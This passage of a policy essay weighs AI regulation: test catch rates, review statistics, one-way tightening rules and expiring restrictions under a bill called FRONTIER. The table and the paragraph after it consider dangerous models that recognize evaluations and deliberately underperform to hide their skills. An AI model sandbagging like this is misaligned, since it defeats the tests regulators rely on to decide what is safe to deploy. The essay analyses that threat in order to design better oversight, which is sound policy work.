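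| Arrangement | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Test with the first checker | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Test alone, if dangerous models often hide their skills | 1 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Stricter test | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10.8 |

The third row assumes that the test misses three quarters of the dangerous models because they underperform on it. Repeating the test would hardly help, since a model that recognized the test once would probably recognize it again. Embedded assessors might help. If they investigated the models that passed and found half of the 3 dangerous ones the test missed, the total caught would rise from 1 to 2.5, though they would also add some false alarms.

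A yearly review would have very few cases by which to judge a test. If there are four dangerous models a year, a test that misses a quarter of such models still has a 32 percent chance of catching all four, so a year without a known miss is weak evidence that the test works well. After three years and 12 dangerous models, the chance of a perfect record is only about 3 percent, but by then the models would have changed. Reviewers would learn more by planting known skills in trial models and counting how many the test finds.

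### Free to tighten, obliged to justify loosening

A natural rule for such reviews is that officials may tighten the requirements at their discretion but must publish evidence before loosening them. Industry usually pushes for looser requirements, and the worst mistakes from loosening are the hardest to undo.

The July version of FRONTIER lets officials raise the compute threshold by regulation, which exempts more models, but does not let them lower it. The bill directs them to consider advances in algorithms, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If a dangerous model appeared at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to ask Congress to change the law to cover it.

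Letting officials tighten the test freely can also lead to bad decisions. The stricter test in the table misses only 10% of dangerous models but flags 30% of harmless ones. It catches 0.6 more dangerous models a year and restricts 7.2 more harmless ones, at a cost of about $1.3 billion for each extra dangerous model caught. That may be a reasonable price, but this rule would let officials impose the test after one alarming headline without calculating what it would cost.

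Reversing the decision would then be difficult, because users cannot show that a model is safe if they are not allowed to use it. People who would have benefited from a delayed medical model will never know to complain. Large developers may welcome the burden because it falls harder on smaller companies. A requirement that costs $20 million a year takes 0.4 percent of revenue at a company with $5 billion, but two thirds at a start-up with $30 million. The Delaney Clause kept some harmless substances out of food for decades, and a one-way rule for AI could similarly keep useful models off the market.

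The 1976 genetic engineering guidelines began strict and later loosened, mainly because researchers could run experiments to test whether their fears were justified. An AI rule could copy this by letting approved users work with restricted models and report what they find. It could also let officials add a requirement immediately, but only for a fixed period, such as a year. The requirement would then lapse unless officials published evidence for keeping it, and the minimum in the statute would stay in force throughout.

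If a restriction has an end date, companies can wait for it to expire. A year without accidents is weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, since the restriction may have prevented them. The decision to renew should therefore depend on what the models can do in tests and when approved users work with them, rather than on the number of accidents.
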